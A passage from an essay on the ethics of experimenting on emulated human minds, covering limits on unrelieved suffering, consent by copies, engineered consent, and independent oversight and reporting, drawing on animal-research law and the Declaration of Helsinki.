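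Limiting suffering in experiments can cause more suffering than it prevents. Carbone describes a campaign by the Humane Society of the United States that asks universities to pledge not to allow severe unalleviated pain or distress in their laboratories. The pledge would seem to rule out animal studies of how advanced cancer causes intense pain, however many patients might benefit. Similarly, a limit on how long a variant may be severely depressed could keep researchers from discovering the worst effects of an edit that thousands of people then adopt.

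The best reason for having a limit anyway is that the people who estimate the benefits usually want to run the test. The 500 copy-years in the example came from three guesses: the 10 percent chance of harm and the two detection rates. An optimistic team could easily overstate the benefit tenfold, but it would find it much harder to deny that a variant has been in severe distress for six weeks.

The European wording would need changing for emulations. It forbids severe, lasting suffering that "cannot be ameliorated", but an emulation's operators can nearly always end its suffering by stopping the program, so the limit, read literally, would hardly ever apply. A better rule would cover severe suffering that the team chooses not to relieve, and would measure its duration in simulated time.

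If there is a limit, the team must decide what to do with a variant that reaches it. Animal researchers usually kill the animal. Carbone sums up the principle as "pain counts; death doesn't", since the rules treat killing as the ultimate painkiller, and it is the main way of managing pain in cancer studies. Bradley and Saad think that deleting an emulated person is itself a serious wrong. They also doubt that storing the variant instead would solve the problem. Someone has to decide when to make backups and ensure that nobody eventually destroys them, and making more copies risks wrongfully creating more minds. A team that stored its failed variants would need a plan, and money, for repairing and waking them.

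Researchers might also try to make up for a bad month with many good years. Bradley and Saad call this offsetting and quote Schwitzgebel's objection to it. Having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose, even if the rise did her more good than the punch does harm. A benefit to one copy also doesn't make up for a wrong to another, so giving the successful variants happy lives doesn't compensate the failed ones. A long and pleasant life after the test is still much better for a variant than deletion, and it may be part of what a person would want before agreeing to take part.

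Carbone also mentions limiting the total pain that each field of research may cause, so that the field would have to ration it, but considers this unworkable for now because nobody can measure an animal's total pain as clearly as a budget. Emulations would make the total easier to track, since software could record how many days each copy spent at each mood rating, though the total would be only as reliable as the ratings.

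### Consent in research on people

The necessity exception comes from a system that gives an animal's interests less weight than a person's. An emulated adult would have a person's memories and understanding, so the rules for research on people, which start from consent, are a better guide to whether the team may use this subject, even if the rest of the argument for withholding relief holds.

People volunteer for painful experiments. The volunteers in the citalopram experiment agreed to mildly painful electric shocks, and the healthy men in the ice-water experiment kept their hands in the water until they chose to take them out. In both cases the pain was brief, and the volunteers knew roughly what it would be like and could stop.

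A variant could have the same right to stop. The variants that felt worst would tend to leave first, but the team could count each request to leave as a result, as it would with a stopping rule. A depressed variant might not bother to ask, or to press a button for relief, so the team would need to step in at a set level of distress even without a request.

Patients in a placebo group are a closer comparison, because researchers withhold something that might help them. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, normally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. They may give a placebo instead only if there are compelling scientific reasons and going without the proven treatment exposes patients to no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm.

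This rule resembles the necessity exception in animal law, but it also requires consent and permits much less harm. A team could perhaps leave a consenting variant in a mildly low mood for a month, but it could not let the variant become severely depressed to find out how bad the depression gets. Restoring an earlier snapshot wouldn't clearly reverse the harm, because it would produce a copy that had never been depressed, while the copy that lived through the depression would be either stored or deleted.

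The Declaration is stricter still about people who can't give consent. If the research is unlikely to benefit them, it may involve only minimal risk and burden, and researchers should respect any refusal. A variant left too confused by an edit to understand the test would belong to this group. By the standards of human research, the team would then have to relieve the variant or end its run, even though badly failed variants may be the ones the team most wants to study.

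### Consenting for a later copy

The variant may not be able to consent, but the person it came from could have consented beforehand. The team could take the snapshot just after that person agreed, so every copy would wake up remembering agreeing. People often make binding decisions for their future selves. For example, some patients with bipolar disorder sign a Ulysses contract, instructing doctors to treat them during a later episode even if they refuse.

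A Ulysses contract is meant to benefit the person who signs it, who also lives with the consequences. But someone who agrees to a test of an edit may feel none of its effects, while a copy suffers for a month. If copies are separate people from the moment they branch, the signer has consented on someone else's behalf, but if each branch is a continuation of the signer, the consent is more like an ordinary decision about one's own future. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, so a team shouldn't rely on the signer's consent alone.

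The team could wake each copy before making the edit, explain that it is a copy, and ask again for its consent. This takes little effort, and the copy is still as capable of deciding as the original was. Copies from one snapshot will tend to give the same answer, so the first refusal should make the team doubt the whole plan. Answers given after the edit are harder to trust, because the edit may have changed the values or judgment that produce them. If an edit made people more compliant, its variants would keep agreeing to continue because of the edit. An unedited twin could then speak for the variant, since it would know best what the variant used to want.

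Bradley and Saad raise several doubts about consent that a developer has engineered. Emma's makers might shape her until she agrees to what they do, but she could not have consented to the shaping, which came first. Her consent would have to be informed, yet her makers constantly deceive her as part of their safety testing. Bradley and Saad also argue that the evidence for consent has to be stronger when a procedure harms someone for the benefit of others, as when a person donates a kidney to a stranger. And because Emma's mind keeps changing, agreeing at one time doesn't guarantee that she would agree later.

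A variant copied from an adult avoids the first problem, because the person existed before the company did anything. The others remain, and copying adds a new way to engineer consent. Bradley and Saad imagine that Emma's makers learn which state suits each task, and that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. A company could similarly search for the state in which a person is most likely to consent. It might not even need to search, because it could ask many copies. If each copy had a 95 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, asking 50 would produce at least one yes 92 percent of the time. The company could then keep the copy that agreed and delete the rest. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to see every request and every refusal.

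An edit could even make a variant glad to suffer for the test. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Schwitzgebel and Garza. Its builders give it a joyful desire to plunge into the sun and send back data. Creating it may be wrong if the mission is trivial, because the probe would then lack self-respect. Bradley and Saad extend this to copies of Emma that exist only for testing, and say that creating them would be wrong even if being tested were one of their deepest wishes. A practical objection is that a variant that enjoys its own low mood no longer shows how the edit being tested would affect anyone else.

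### Who should decide

Developers have a reason to get this decision wrong. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma's makers have no incentive to prevent her suffering as such, only to prevent her from appearing to suffer. In a test of an edit, the easiest way to do that is to give relief that reduces a variant's complaints, whether or not it eases the distress behind them.

Such relief would also help the company's edits pass. In the example, 96 percent of edits pass the test with relief and 91 percent pass without it. About 6 percent of those that pass with relief are harmful, compared with about 1 percent of those that pass without it. A company could therefore hide harms while taking credit for kindness. Another company might claim that withholding relief is necessary in order to avoid the expense of developing good relief. A reviewer has to guard against both, and would miss the first by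 asking only whether the variants received relief.

American animal law offers a partial model. According to Carbone, the 1970 rules left the decision to withhold relief to the laboratory's veterinarian, but it later moved to a committee on which the veterinarian has one vote. The U.S. Code requires at least three members, including a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the institution, who represents the community's interest in the animals' welfare. But the institution's chief executive appoints every member, and committees can set quite different standards from one another.

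The law also bars government inspectors from interrupting research in progress. That protects experiments on animals, which an interruption might ruin. It would be a poor rule for emulations, since operators can pause a run and resume it later without the emulation noticing. An outside inspector could have the power to halt any run with little harm to the science. Inspections would have to be far more frequent than the twice a year required of the committees, because a variant running at 100 times normal speed would live through 50 years between visits.

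Bradley and Saad consider giving Emma a welfare officer inside the company, and think this might be necessary but would be far from enough. For a test of an edit, statisticians could check whether relief would hide the effect and whether the planned test would detect it. Clinicians who know depression could judge how bad the suffering is likely to be. People who gain nothing from the edit's release should decide whether it is worth that suffering or should be abandoned, and somebody should speak for the variants.

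The company should also have to publish how many variants went without relief, for how long and why, much as American laboratories do for Category E. To address Carbone's criticisms of those reports, the new ones should cover every subject, grade the severity of the suffering and keep their definitions fixed, so that readers can tell whether conditions are improving.

Bradley and Saad also suggest taxing any use of an AI system that would be mistreatment if the system has moral interests, with a higher rate for systems that show more signs of having them. A tax on each day a variant spends in unrelieved distress would discourage companies from claiming too readily that an experiment requires withholding relief. But if the tax depended on reported distress, companies could lower it with relief that only stops the reports. The reviewers would first have to test the relief on copies whose moods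 they could judge independently of what the copies reported.
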